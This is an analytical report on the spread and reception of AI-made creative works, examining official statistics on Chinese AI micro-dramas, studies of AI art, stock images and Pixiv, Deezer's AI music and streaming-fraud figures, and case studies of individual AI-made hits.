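Copying has also become faster. A producer cited in *AI Short Drama Boom Could End in Losses for 99% of Newcomers* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says that imitating a live-action drama takes at least half a month, while a team with enough computing power can replicate an AI drama in a day or two. Most AI dramas hold their peak audience for only one or two weeks, so a fast copy can take viewers while the original is still popular.

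### How many new micro-dramas use AI?

The official counts for 2026 come from the National Radio and Television Administration, which regulates the industry, and from two industry associations:

| Months of 2026 | Counted by | New micro-dramas | Share made with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | China Netcasting Services Association | 128,000 | 95% |
| April–June | China Netcasting Services Association | 239,000 | 64% |
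| January–August | Regulator | 430,000 | Over 90% |
| January–September | Beijing Netcasting Services Association | 490,000 | Over 90% |
| January–October | Regulator | About 550,000 | Over 94% |

The quarterly figures appear in Lu (2026), in *The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas*, and the others in articles by Yicai, Zhang and Xinhua.

These shares can't all be right. As Xu points out, the national association counted about 275,000 AI dramas among 367,000 releases in the first half of the year. Even if every later release had used AI, the share for the first ten months would be only 83%. The association's figures also imply that releases without AI jumped from about 6,000 in the first quarter to 86,000 in the second.

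Xu suspects that the two bodies classify comic dramas differently. These dramas are animated shows based on comics or web novels, with moving panels, voices and music. For AI's share to reach 94% by October, about 59,000 of the first-half titles that the association classed as live-action would have to count as AI. Xu found no published definition from either body, so AI's share of releases could be anywhere from two thirds to nearly all. The two bodies' totals may not be comparable either. Subtracting the association's first-half total from the regulator's August total leaves only 32,000 releases a month for July and August, compared with 80,000 a month in the second quarter.

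The growth figures are just as uncertain. The regulator's total for ten months was 17 times its total for all of 2025, which implies about 32,000 releases that year. But DataEye counted 198,600 new micro-dramas on Douyin alone in 2025. The regulator may have left out many small productions in 2025 that it now counts. Douyin had 2.6 times as many new AI dramas in the first half of 2026 as new micro-dramas of every kind in the first half of 2025, a large increase but far less than 17-fold.

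### AI's share of viewing

AI dramas had 4% of "core plays" in the first quarter, according to figures from the national association that Xu found in a commentary. The commentary didn't define the term. DataEye's figures for the Spring Festival holiday in February suggest a similar share. Live-action dramas drew 25 times as many plays as AI dramas, so AI dramas had one play in 26, or 3.8%.

GMT8 Press' *AI reshapes the production mode of short drama* (2026) cites a DataEye figure that seems to contradict this, with AI dramas making up nearly 30% of 8.67 billion holiday views. The 8.67 billion most likely covers only comic dramas. Micro-dramas on Douyin drew 219 billion plays in December 2025, or about 64 billion per nine days, the length of the holiday. If AI dramas had 30% of the 8.67 billion views, or 2.6 billion, then live-action dramas, with 25 times as many, had 65 billion, which is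 close to that estimate. AI dramas would then have had nearly 30% of comic-drama views but only about 4% of all micro-drama views.

AI's share was probably much larger by the summer. *AI短剧半年规模超220亿* (Yang, 2026), an article in the *China Securities Journal*, reports DataEye's first-half figures for Douyin, where AI dramas drew 155.8 billion plays in June, equal to 71% of the plays for all micro-dramas on the app in December. GMT8 Press' *Douyin Group Short Drama Copyright Center* (2026) reports that daily viewing time for live-action dramas nearly tripled in the year to May 2026. If plays grew at the same pace, from 103 billion in May 2025 to about 300 billion, AI dramas had about a third of all plays in June. Some of the increase from 4% may come from a difference in definitions, because the June figure includes comic dramas.

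Live-action dramas still do better per title, but it is hard to tell by how much. Xu calculates that the average live-action title had 1,250 times as many plays as the average AI title over the Spring Festival, using a count of about 50 AI titles for every live-action one. The 1,250 figure is probably far too high, because the live-action count seems to include only recent titles, while the plays may include the whole back catalogue. There were about 128,000 AI and animated titles at the time, which implies only about 2,600 live-action ones, but Douyin alone carried about 200,000 micro-dramas at the end of 2025.

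A rough alternative is to divide all plays in a period by the number of new titles. This gives 7.8 million plays per title on Douyin in 2025, when most titles were still live action, and 2.3 million for AI dramas in the first half of 2026. By this measure the gap is only about threefold, although the figures cover different periods and both totals include plays of older titles.

Yang also reports that average monthly plays per comic drama rose from 789,000 in January to 4.13 million in June, and interprets this as an improvement in quality. But 155.8 billion plays divided by 4.13 million gives 37,700 titles, about as many as producers released in one month. DataEye seems to have divided the plays of all titles by the number of new ones. If so, the average would rise as older titles accumulated, even if new dramas did no better.

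### Have hits become rarer?

Huang Qiang of Kunlun Tech counted about 2,450 hits among the 490,000 releases, or 0.5%, but Zhang gives no definition of a hit. DataEye uses 100 million plays as a cutoff, which makes it possible to compare AI dramas with earlier ones:

| New titles on Douyin | Passed 100 million plays | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI dramas, first half of 2026 | 1,055 of 221,900 by the end of June | 0.48% |
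| All micro-dramas, 2025 | 1,146 of 198,600 in their month of release | 0.58% |
| All micro-dramas, February–December 2025 | Roughly 4,250 of 189,900 by the end of December | About 2.2% |

The last row uses the growth in the number of titles above the mark, from 1,175 in January to 5,427 in December. Some of those titles came out before February, so the true rate for new releases was probably below 2.2%. The AI dramas had between zero and six months to reach the mark, which puts them between the two measures for 2025. Their hit rate was therefore probably lower than the earlier one, perhaps by a factor of two or three. But a rate of 0.5% isn't unusual for a creative market. Less than 0.5% of new American books reached the *New York Times* hardcover lists.

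The 2025 figures probably include comic dramas, some of which producers made with AI, so they aren't a pure baseline from before AI. Huanqiu's *从"拼量"到"提质"* (2026) reports that more than 60,000 comic dramas were released on Douyin that year. The cutoff also became easier to reach as the audience grew. Monthly plays on Douyin rose more than sixfold during 2025, and the share of new titles that passed 100 million plays in their month of release rose from 0.09% in January to 0.84% in December.

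The hit rate among AI dramas doesn't seem to have fallen during 2026. Lv and colleagues report that of the 127,800 AI and animated shows available at the end of February, fewer than 150, or 0.1%, had passed 100 million views. Of the 44,200 AI dramas new to Douyin in April, 267, or 0.6%, had done so. These figures come from different reports and cover different groups of titles, so they are only weak evidence that the rate rose.

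The Beijing association's report concludes that AI has increased output and lowered the share of hits. The number of hits can still rise when this happens. On Steam, for example, the number of new games passing Valve's $10,000 mark tripled between 2013 and 2019, while their share of releases fell.

The total number of hits probably rose in 2026. AI dramas alone produced 1,055 on Douyin in six months, while the number of titles of any kind above 100 million plays grew by about 1,300 in the first half of 2025. Live-action viewing was also growing quickly in 2026.

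Viewing of AI dramas is heavily concentrated. The 1,055 hits had at least 105.5 billion plays between them, so about half a percent of titles drew at least a fifth of the total. Xinhua reports that 1.3% of AI dramas reach 50 million views. If that share holds for the same group of titles, the top 1.3% drew at least 38% of the plays. Both shares are minimums because many hits went well past the cutoff, so viewing of AI dramas isn't necessarily less concentrated than revenue from Steam games, where the top 1% earned about 94% of the estimated total.

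An AI drama that cost 20,000 yuan to make needs far fewer views to break even than one that cost 200,000. Xinhua uses a single break-even point of 50 million views and concludes that the 98.7% of AI dramas below it lose money. The share that lose money is probably very high, but it can't be calculated from a single cutoff.

### Do the same studios keep making hits?

In 2025, ten dramas passed 100 million on the popularity index of Hongguo, a free drama app owned by Douyin's parent company, ByteDance. One studio, Tinghuadao, made nine of them, though it had only 41 dramas on DataEye's lists of popular titles that year, compared with 169 for the most prolific studio. This suggests that hits aren't mostly luck, since luck should spread them across many producers.

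This suggests that skill matters in micro-dramas, but it may also reflect an existing audience. Seven of the ten dramas belonged to series, and later seasons started with viewers who had liked the earlier ones. A successful studio may also get better placement in the app. These figures mostly cover live-action work, and nobody has published a similar breakdown of AI dramas by the producer's experience.

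Yang quotes a forecast by Chen Ruiqing, chairman of the drama company Dianzhong, that leading companies will take more than 70% of the market. Chen reasons that owning good stories, writing scripts and having taste will matter more as production gets cheaper. His company is one of those that would benefit.

### How a feed decides what people see

About 1,800 new micro-dramas appear in China every day, too many for anyone to look through. On a short-video app, most people watch whatever the app plays next, so a video that the ranking program rarely selects has almost no chance of being seen. *Examining AI-generated historical narratives and their reception* (2026) describes TikTok's main feed as balancing more of what people already like with new topics.

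A simplified feed shows how this can create hits. Suppose an app tests 1,000 new videos on 500 viewers each, then shows each of the ten that viewers finished most often to another million people. Those ten videos, 1% of the total, get about 95% of all plays.

The test also involves luck. If 32% of potential viewers would finish one video and 30% would finish another, the weaker video still does better in a test with 500 viewers each about a quarter of the time. If ten times as many videos arrive but the app has the same number of test plays, each video gets only 50 viewers, and the weaker one wins about 41% of the time. More uploads can therefore make success more random even if their average quality stays the same. Real feeds also use other information, including a creator's past results, which helps established creators and makes their results depend less on luck.

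Platforms and regulators also influence the ranking. Chen (2026), in *China's micro-drama users surpass 800 million as market tops 100 billion yuan*, reports that the regulator is guiding platforms to open special sections for live-action dramas. According to Xu, a regulator official also promised to support live-action dramas through funding, algorithms and awards. Douyin's copyright centre has set aside at least 1.5 billion yuan for live-action dramas in 2026. By contrast, the short-video app Kuaishou offers makers of high-quality AI videos cash and extra exposure. The gap in plays between live-action and AI dramas therefore partly reflects what platforms chose to promote, and isn't a direct measure of what viewers prefer.

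By mid-September, platforms had also removed 68,000 micro-dramas that broke the rules, and more than 90% of the removed content was AI-made. The removals equal 16% of the releases up to August, although some of the removed titles may have been older.

### AI videos on TikTok and Instagram

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI images and videos appear in TikTok and Instagram search results. In June 2025, researchers at AI Forensics created new accounts in Spain, Germany and Poland and searched for 13 hashtags, including #trump, #health and #history in several languages. Two people independently checked the top 30 results for each search. On TikTok, 183 of 720 results contained AI imagery on the first date and 161 of 690 did ten days later, about a quarter each time. On Instagram, the share was below 5%.

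Accounts that post mainly or only AI material had uploaded more than 80% of the AI content in the TikTok results. Stanusch and colleagues describe a strategy of posting many videos in the hope that a few spread widely, much like that of the writers who publish hundreds of books on Amazon. Only about half of the AI content on TikTok had a label.

AI videos made up a quarter of these search results, but their share of TikTok viewing may differ. The researchers chose some topics because AI images about them had already gone viral, and they avoided the main feed because it changes with each person's behavior. They also didn't know what share of all uploads with these hashtags was AI-made, so they couldn't tell whether TikTok's search favored AI videos or had many to choose from.

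*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) compares AI's share of viral posts with its share of all posts, but only among social media posts containing misinformation. It defines a viral post as one in the top 1% for reposts, likes and replies that month. AI-made videos were 1.25 times as common among viral video posts as among all video posts, and the figure for AI-made images was 1.56. This is the reverse of the pattern for books and games. A false but striking image may spread because people believe it or want to argue about it, so the result probably doesn't carry over to fiction.

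In *The 2026 World Cup, Anime Edition*, Chowdhury and Chang (2026) studied videos that show real footballers in the style of Japanese animation. They collected 2,021 Instagram posts from April to August 2026 by searching for "anime" and "world cup". All 100 videos they checked at random were AI-made. The posts had about 490 million views in total, an average of 242,000 each. Many came from accounts that already had an audience, with a median of about 66,700 followers.

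Half of the 1,548 videos that the researchers could compare shared footage with at least one other video. After adjusting for each account's number of followers, they found that the second post with the same material typically got 29% as many views per day as the first, and later posts got 14%. Being early therefore seems to matter a great deal, but there are several possible reasons. Viewers may have tired of the material, or the later accounts may have had less interested followers. Instagram also announced in 2024 that it would favor the original when recommending identical posts, so its ranking may have reduced the copies' views.

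### Sora and YouTube

OpenAI's Sora app had a feed that contained only AI clips. *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026) describes it as a vertical feed of ten-second videos that people could like, comment on and remix. The app became the most downloaded in Apple's App Store within three days of its launch, with more than 164,000 downloads.

For *Measured from the feed* (2026), Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues recorded every public video on Sora's feed for 54 days between February and April 2026. They found 3.3 million, or about 61,000 a day. If each clip lasted ten seconds, that would be 170 hours of new video a day. OpenAI closed the app shortly afterwards.

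The researchers were estimating the environmental cost of AI video, so they counted videos, not views. Their data can't show how unevenly Sora's users spread their attention, or whether too few people were watching. They point out that video is expensive to generate, which could have been reason enough to close a service that was still popular. Sora also made only a small share of all AI video. Using other companies' figures as well, the researchers estimate that AI video services produce at least 6.2 billion clips a year, most of which never appear on a public feed.

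The evidence for YouTube is much weaker. Stanusch and colleagues mention that in May 2025, four of the ten channels "with the most subscribers" used AI material in every video. This probably refers to subscribers gained that month, since the largest channels overall were long-established ones such as MrBeast. Some of the AI channels showed signs of artificially inflated growth and view counts. The figure suggests that a few AI channels can grow very quickly, but it doesn't show how the typical one does or what share of YouTube's views AI channels get. The situation may also have changed since July 2025, when YouTube updated its rules to better identify mass-produced and repetitive videos.

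### AI-made films in cinemas

*Sanxingdui: Future Past*, which its promoters call China's first AI feature film for cinemas, opened on 23 October 2026. By 11 November it had taken 1.8 million yuan (about $270,000), according to Xinhua. That is a little over 1% of the 142 million yuan that Chinese cinemas took on an average day in 2025.

A single film can't show how audiences respond to AI features in general, and most conventional films also do badly. But selling a feature is harder than getting someone to play a clip on a feed. A cinema-goer has to choose the film in advance, pay for a ticket and watch for much longer. Changing faces and gaps in the plot are also easier to overlook in a two-minute episode. The producer, BONA Film Group, calls the film an experiment and is already making another.

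## Pictures and music: established creators, newcomers and streams

Picture-sharing sites keep a dated record of what each artist posts, so researchers can follow the same people before and after they start using AI. In music, the French streaming service Deezer publishes figures on both the AI tracks it receives and how often people play them, which is rare.

### Artists before and after they start using AI

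*Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024), the first large study of this kind, covers more than 4 million works by about 53,000 artists on a large art-sharing site. About 5,800 of the artists were known to have started using image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Zhou and Lee compared changes in these artists' work with changes in the work of artists who had not adopted AI.

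Adopters posted about 7 extra pictures in the month they started and about 15 extra in the next. The increase then shrank but didn't disappear, and the researchers estimated the gain over time at 25%. The share of views that led someone to mark a picture as a favorite also rose, from about 2% before adoption to 3% by the sixth month.

A higher rate of favorites per view doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. A picture with 1,000 views and a 2% rate gets 20 favorites. If the artist uploads more pictures and each gets only 600 views, a 3% rate yields 18 favorites per picture. The artist may still gain overall from the extra pictures.

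On average, the subjects and visual style of adopters' pictures became more alike. Their most unusual subjects became more unusual, although this result was only marginally significant. Artists who moved toward newer subjects after adopting AI tended to earn more favorites per view, whether or not their earlier work had been original. This gain seemed largest for artists who already had the most original visual style. This may mean that AI helps artists more when they are already skilled, but the findings about favorites are only correlations, and originality is just one part of skill.

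A few artists received most of the favorites in every group, but favorites were spread more evenly among adopters than among other artists. This could happen even if favorites per picture stayed as lopsided as before, because someone who posts 30 pictures a month has more chances to make up for a flop than someone who posts 10.

Zhou and Lee compare each artist's work with that artist's earlier work, so author selection is less of a problem than in a simple comparison of AI-made and other pictures. An artist who regains enthusiasm may still start posting more and try a new tool in the same month, but Zhou and Lee tested for this and concluded that it did not explain their results.

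### More new ideas from more pictures

In *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) studied 31,076 digital artists between August 2021 and December 2023 to see who contributes new ideas. They turned each picture's subject into text and placed it in a mathematical space where similar subjects are close together. They counted pictures as new ideas if they were at the edge of what the group had explored, like the points on a map that would touch a rubber band stretched around them all.

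Adopters contributed 2.2% more edge pictures than similar artists who did not use AI, but 2.1% fewer when the researchers limited them to the same number of pictures. Adopters therefore found more new ideas only because they made more pictures, and each picture was less likely to contain one. The researchers call this decline in novelty per picture a dilution effect. It does not describe how much money or attention each picture received.

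Before image generators became widely available, the top 10% of future adopters contributed nearly 35% of their group's edge pictures. Their share rose after Midjourney's release in early 2022, then fell to about 23% by late 2023 as more adopters contributed. Among artists who never adopted AI, the top 10%'s share stayed above 30% throughout.

The researchers call the top 20% of contributors "masterminds" because they found new ideas repeatedly, while most other artists did so only occasionally. But the masterminds among the adopters also posted 4.4 times as many pictures, and repeated success can come from volume alone. If every picture had a 2% chance of being at the edge, someone who posted 44 pictures a month would have at least one edge picture in 59% of months, compared with 18% for someone who posted 10. The researchers also ranked artists by their contributions over the whole period,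 so the top group includes people who became prolific only after they adopted AI.

Artists who had explored few subjects before adopting AI increased their output the most, and their number of new ideas rose with it. Those who had already explored widely hardly posted more and produced new ideas at about the same rate. If exploring many subjects is a skill, AI had a levelling effect, but through more attempts rather than better ones. A skilled artist who wants the same benefit would also have to post more, and might have to accept a lower average.

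These findings don't show whose work becomes popular, because the researchers didn't measure whether anyone liked the pictures at the edge. A picture can be there because nobody else wanted to draw that subject. Most of the artists were hobbyists, who may be more willing than professionals to publish experiments.

### A stock-image marketplace that admitted AI

Stock images are ready-made pictures that businesses and publishers license for articles, websites and adverts. In December 2022, a large marketplace began to accept AI-made images if artists labeled them, but it still banned AI-made images that feature real brands. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used the branded images as a comparison group. Their data cover about 3.3 million images by 62,124 artists, found through 1,841 search terms.

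Their estimates changed considerably in a newer version of the study, which Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, summarizes:

| Effect of admitting AI-made images | May 2025 version | May 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +78% | +136% |
| Active artists | +88% | +47% |
| Active artists not using AI | −23% | −29% |
| Images sold | +39% | +82% |
| Other images sold | Fell substantially | −28% |

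The effects have the same direction in both versions, but their size is uncertain. Part of the uncertainty may come from the comparison group. Before AI, 82% of new images in the branded markets sold, compared with 24% in the others, so the two kinds of market were very different. Some artists sell in both. If they moved their effort from branded to AI-made images, the comparison would exaggerate the growth.

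The newer estimates imply that for every 100 new images the marketplace would have had without AI, it had 236 with it. Production of non-AI images fell by 15%, so 85 of the 236 were not AI-made and the other 64% or so were. The same calculation gives AI-made images about 60% of sales. On Amazon, by contrast, AI-made books had a far smaller share of ratings than of releases.

Stock images may be different because buyers need a picture that fits a particular purpose and prefer one that others haven't used. An image's earlier popularity is then a reason to avoid it, the opposite of cumulative advantage. Every image also costs the same under a buyer's subscription. In the researchers' sample, 73% of images had never sold. The researchers could see only whether an image had ever sold, not how many times, so they can't tell whether a few became hits, though they think most images that sell do so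 only once.

In the 2025 version, artists who didn't use AI lost more ground in markets for pictures without people than in markets for pictures with people. A picture of a recognizable person needs that person's legal permission, which is harder to arrange for an AI-made face. Production in some small, specialized markets shifted almost entirely to AI.

Goldberg thinks the artists who left were mostly the weaker ones. In *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), he says that "the good ones stay and the bad ones leave". His evidence is that the average quality of images made without AI rose by about 2%. "Quality" here is a program's prediction of whether an image will sell, based on images from before AI. The program can tell a sold image from an unsold one about 72% of the time, so a 2% rise is only modest evidence. Some of the missing artists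 may also have switched to AI instead of leaving.

Artists who stayed without using AI seem to have worked harder for the same result. The number of non-AI artists fell by 29%, their images by 15% and their sales by 28%, so the average remaining artist made about 20% more images but sold about as many as before. These per-artist figures are rough because they combine separate estimates.

The two versions also differ on variety. The earlier one found that variety rose by 28% to 35%, while the newer one finds AI-made images heavily concentrated in a few types. Artists who don't use AI have responded by moving into niches, which may explain some of the variety buyers still find.

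### Established anime and manga artists

Most artists on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime- and manga-style art, did not adopt AI. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied what happened to these artists after October 2022, when Anlatan released NovelAI, an image generator that was unusually good at this style. A month later, about 22% of new illustrations were AI-made, but only 4% of new comics were, because the generator couldn't keep a character's hair or clothes the same from one panel to the next. The researchers therefore compared illustrators with comic artists.

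Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The fall was 14.3% for illustrators who usually linked to a shop or a paid subscription, compared with 9.4% for the others. It also depended on how much people had posted before:

| Illustrators, by earlier uploads per month | Change in uploads |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | About −15% |
| Between the top 1% and the median | −7% to −10% |
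| Bottom half | +7% |

The table groups illustrators by output, not skill or popularity, so it doesn't show that the best ones cut back the most. The researchers suggest that AI may have helped less active artists with sketches and details, but their data can't show whether they used it this way.

Illustrators had a good reason to post less, because new bookmarks per illustration fell by 28.5% to 32.4% relative to comics. Bookmarks fell further for franchises with many AI-made pictures, such as certain video games, which suggests that competition from AI was part of the cause. The link between AI-made pictures and uploads was weaker and not quite statistically significant. If some viewers moved from illustrations to comics, the comparison overstates how much illustrators lost.

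Illustrators whose earlier subjects attracted the most AI-made pictures adapted by using fewer of the tags common on such pictures and by drawing characters from a wider range of franchises.

Fewer than 0.5% of established artists went on to post mainly AI-made work. Newcomers who joined after NovelAI's release posted about 90% of all AI-made pictures. Newcomer illustrators who mainly used AI uploaded an average of 15.3 works a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators. NovelAI therefore did more to bring in very productive newcomers than to change how established artists worked. Some established artists may have used AI for sketches without saying so, which would make the true adoption rate higher.

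The few AI-made illustrations by established artists received about 63 bookmarks a month in their first three months, compared with 75 for their other illustrations. The 75 includes pictures from before October 2022, when illustrations drew more attention, so the real gap may be smaller. This comparison also doesn't show how well the newcomers did. The data end in March 2023, six months after the release, and newer generators are much better at keeping characters consistent, so comic artists may no longer be protected.

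The loss of attention on Pixiv also affects how to read Zhou and Lee's results, because they measured adopters' gains against artists who did not use AI. If AI-made pictures also hurt those artists on the site Zhou and Lee studied, part of the adopters' apparent gain reflects those artists' losses.

### AI tracks on Deezer

Deezer runs new music through its own detector and counts only tracks that are entirely AI-generated, so a song with human vocals over an AI-made backing track is not included. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026) reports that chief executive Alexis Lanternier told Reuters that songs made with some AI help are harder to detect. Experienced musicians who use AI for part of a song are probably missing from the figures.

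Deezer's successive announcements give the following totals. The last column comes from dividing the number of AI tracks by their share:

| Date | AI tracks per day | Share of uploads | Other tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | About 91,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | About 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | About 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | About 95,000 |
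| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | Not calculable |

Uploads of other music hardly changed, so AI tracks account for nearly all of the growth. The same was true of e-books on Amazon.

AI tracks receive far less listening. *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* (Music Business Worldwide) reports that they accounted for 1% to 3% of streams in April, and that Deezer had classed 85% of those streams as fraudulent. If only 15% were genuine, genuine listening to AI tracks made up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Deezer's newest full statement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), still gives 1% to 3% but says "up to" 85% of AI streams were fraudulent in 2025, so the genuine share could be somewhat higher.

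### Streaming fraud

Streaming fraudsters upload music and collect royalties by having automated accounts play it. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, explains that streaming services pay royalties from a limited pool, so every fraudulent payment leaves less for everyone else. Suppose a service shares $1 million among 100 million plays, or one cent per play. If a fraudster adds 10 million plays without being caught, each play earns about 0.91 cents, and the fraudster takes about $91,000 that would have gone to other musicians.

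AI tracks are useful for streaming fraud because they cost almost nothing to make. Ten million plays spread across 10,000 songs, at 1,000 plays each, attract less notice than ten million plays of one unknown song. Deezer doesn't pay royalties for the fraudulent streams it detects.

Most fraudulent streams on Deezer still seem to be of music that isn't AI-generated. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that 8% of all streams were fraudulent. If AI tracks make up 1% to 3% of streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, they account for roughly a tenth to a third of fraudulent streams.

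The figures describe streams, not uploads, so they don't establish Wendel's claim that AI tracks are evidently uploaded mainly for fraud. A small number of tracks could have received nearly all the automated plays, while hobbyists uploaded millions of others that received none.

### Do listeners reject AI music?

These numbers could mean that people don't want AI music, and surveys give some support for that. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate in which interest in AI music fell between May and November 2025, though about a third of people were indifferent. Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026) reports on a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, in which 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, but 61% would listen to it at least once out of curiosity.

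But Deezer makes AI tracks hard to come across. It labels them and leaves them out of its automatic recommendations, staff-made playlists and charts, so a listener usually has to search for one or follow a link. Deezer's policy is therefore part of the reason these tracks get few listens, and listening would be low even if listeners had no objection to AI.

Comparing shares of uploads and streams also understates the popularity of new music of any kind, because people spend much of their listening time on older songs. Suppose a fifth of all genuine plays go to songs uploaded since the start of 2025, and that Deezer's policy reduces plays of AI tracks by 90%. Without the policy, AI tracks would get roughly 7% to 20% of the plays of recent songs, which is close to AI's share of attention for books and games. Both assumptions are invented, and the policy may have a much smaller effect, but the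 example shows how much the raw comparison could understate the popularity of AI tracks.

A service that recommends AI tracks like any others would be a better test. According to Music Business Worldwide, Spotify and Apple Music mostly rely on record labels and distributors to disclose AI use, so an undisclosed AI track can reach listeners there the same way other tracks do. A few AI songs have reached the charts.

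The closest evidence about listening on other services comes from people who transfer their playlists when they switch to Deezer. Of the more than 53,000 people who did this in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. Many people evidently save AI songs without realizing it, so they can't dislike everything about how the songs sound.

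However, the 57% figure is possible even if AI music is a small part of their listening. If each person brought 500 songs and AI tracks were spread evenly among them, 57% of people would have at least one even if only 0.17% of the songs were AI-made. With 200 songs each, the share would be 0.42%. These shares happen to be close to the range for genuine listening on Deezer, although the real share would be higher if a few people had saved many AI tracks.

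Detection errors could also inflate the 57%. If the detector wrongly flagged one human-made song in 1,000, about 39% of people with 500 songs would seem to have an AI track even if none did. Deezer sells its detector to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI music is widespread and hard to notice.

Deezer plans to introduce a switch in December 2026 that removes fully AI-generated music from search results. The share of listeners who turn it on would measure rejection more directly than surveys do, though many people may never open the settings.

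## Case reports: what individual hits show and what they cannot

Journalists have described several AI-made hits by people with no training in film. These stories don't establish that training no longer matters, because journalists chose the people for their success. Suppose untrained people make 8,000 micro-dramas, of which 0.4% become hits, and trained film-makers make 2,000, of which 0.8% become hits. The untrained people then have 32 hits and the film-makers 16, even though a film-maker's drama is twice as likely to become a hit.

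The same problem affects any trait that hits share. If every hit-maker worked at night, that would help explain their success only if people whose work failed were less likely to work at night. Journalists also like surprising stories, so a hit by a former train driver appeals to them more than one by a film studio.

A single case can disprove a claim that something is necessary for a hit. It can also show what skills a creator had before the hit, which is useful when reports describe that person as a beginner.

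### *Armed into the Song Dynasty*

One AI-made micro-drama follows five modern soldiers who travel back to the last years of the Northern Song dynasty, which fell in 1127. According to *AI dramas, delivery rider's poetry, star-free hit film* (Zhang, 2026), it premiered on 21 August 2026 and has grown to 11 seasons and more than 1,100 episodes of one to two minutes. Six people with no film training made it, including a former ride-hailing driver and a delivery driver.

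凤凰网's *对话120亿播放《持械入宋》主创* (2026), an interview with the team, shows that they did have experience. Zhang Hansheng, the 54-year-old lead planner, began learning to make AI video in March 2025. He paid 1,000 yuan for an online course and studied for more than ten hours a day. Team members took paid commissions, at first for clips a few seconds long. In spring 2026, Zhang released two dramas he had made alone. The first passed 10 million plays and the second 100 million. His wider group of about 30 people later made up to 20 dramas a month.

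The team adapted *Armed into the Song Dynasty* from a web novel by an English teacher. They spent about half a month reading the novel, revising the script and designing the characters, and they made about ten episodes before committing to the rest. An ordinary shot took about three attempts, and a complex battle shot often took more than ten. The director, He Xiushan, said the team might give a shot with no visible mistakes only 60 out of 100, and would discard it if it had no emotional effect.

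The team told the Yangtse Evening Post that the first season had a lukewarm reception. They bought no advertising, but every day they read viewers' comments and discussed the mistakes viewers had found. Word of mouth then brought a much larger audience. The series passed 4 billion plays by 8 October, according to 蕃新聞's *AI短劇殺出40億播放量* (2026), and 12 billion by 6 November, a figure that 新浪网's *6人兼职打造AI短剧全网播放120亿* (2026) attributes to the producers. Xinhua was still reporting 4 billion on 12 November.

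Viewers knew the series was AI-made, and some complained about its "AI faces". The Yangtse Evening Post reports that since 1 September a national rule has required every episode of an AI-made micro-drama to carry a disclosure label. If the platforms followed the rule, most of the plays came after the labels appeared, so a label doesn't prevent a hit.

Some details in press reports are unreliable. 蕃新聞 describes the makers as about 30 former stock and fund analysts, which Zhang Hansheng denies. Its figure for computing costs, about 1 million yuan, is a viewer's estimate. Zhang also says reports that returns exceeded 10 million yuan are exaggerated, though he won't give the real figure.

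### *Guixu* and *Fei Yao Zai*

Jiang Lan, who had no film training, made the science-fiction series *Guixu* alone. The series has 12 episodes of about eight minutes each and passed 100 million plays. Computing cost about 2,000 yuan per minute, or roughly 192,000 yuan in total. He also spent at least a week on each episode. At his former salary of nearly 200,000 yuan a year, 12 weeks of work would add about 45,000 yuan.

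Jiang had worked for an e-commerce company and made AI videos on the side. 华龙网's *90后奶爸离职手搓AI短剧《归墟》* (2026) reports that he had already won a 50,000-yuan first prize in a video competition with an entry that took a week and cost a few hundred yuan. His social media account earned a steady income before he left his job in September 2025. He started *Guixu* the following March to practise directing, and planned to stop if people lost interest. By August the series had earned no advertising income, only a share of the platform's revenue, and he was covering the other costs with adverts on his account.

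Total plays for *Guixu* and *Armed into the Song Dynasty* differ by a factor of 120, mostly because the two works differ in length. If the platforms count each episode separately, *Guixu* had about 8 million plays per episode and *Armed into the Song Dynasty* about 12 million.

*Fei Yao Zai*, a series about ghosts and monsters, is also largely the work of one person, apart from the professional voice acting. Its first two episodes received more than 3 million likes and brought its maker nearly 500,000 followers. But he had worked as a director and editor of short videos, according to 新浪网's *AI短剧导演回应手搓单集成本上万* (2026). He tried one shot of a moving scroll 40 or 50 times.

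### *Zombie Scavenger*

Liu Ziyu, a 29-year-old from Yunnan province, spent ten days and 3,000 yuan making a three-and-a-half-minute film about a robot who falls in love with a mannequin. Yan reports in *China ex-train driver creates US$440 short film* that Liu had been a train driver and a wedding photographer. The money went on software subscriptions and usage fees, according to NDTV.

Liu released the film on 9 May 2026. City News Service's *Viral Chinese AI Animated Short Wins Hollywood Acclaim* (2026) reports that by 20 May it had more than 70 million views on Douyin alone and a Hollywood producer was publicly looking for its maker. The producer's praise brought the film attention abroad and led to a job offer, but it probably doesn't explain the first wave of Chinese viewers, since the film was likely already popular when the producer found it. KrASIA reports that the film later passed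 100 million views and that Liu won a directing award from Douyin in June, too late to have caused the initial success.

### Two cases from publishing and one from music

A romance author known as Coral Hart reportedly used chatbots to publish more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year. The novels sold about 50,000 copies in total, Krass reports, or roughly 250 per title, though the median was probably lower. The best-selling AI-made novel in the study of Amazon genre fiction sold more copies than all of Hart's novels combined.

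Publishing many books can be profitable even if none is a hit. If Hart earned $2 per copy, an invented figure, a novel that sold 250 copies would bring in $500, and 200 such novels would bring in $100,000. That would be a good return on books that took very little time to write, but each would have a tiny audience.

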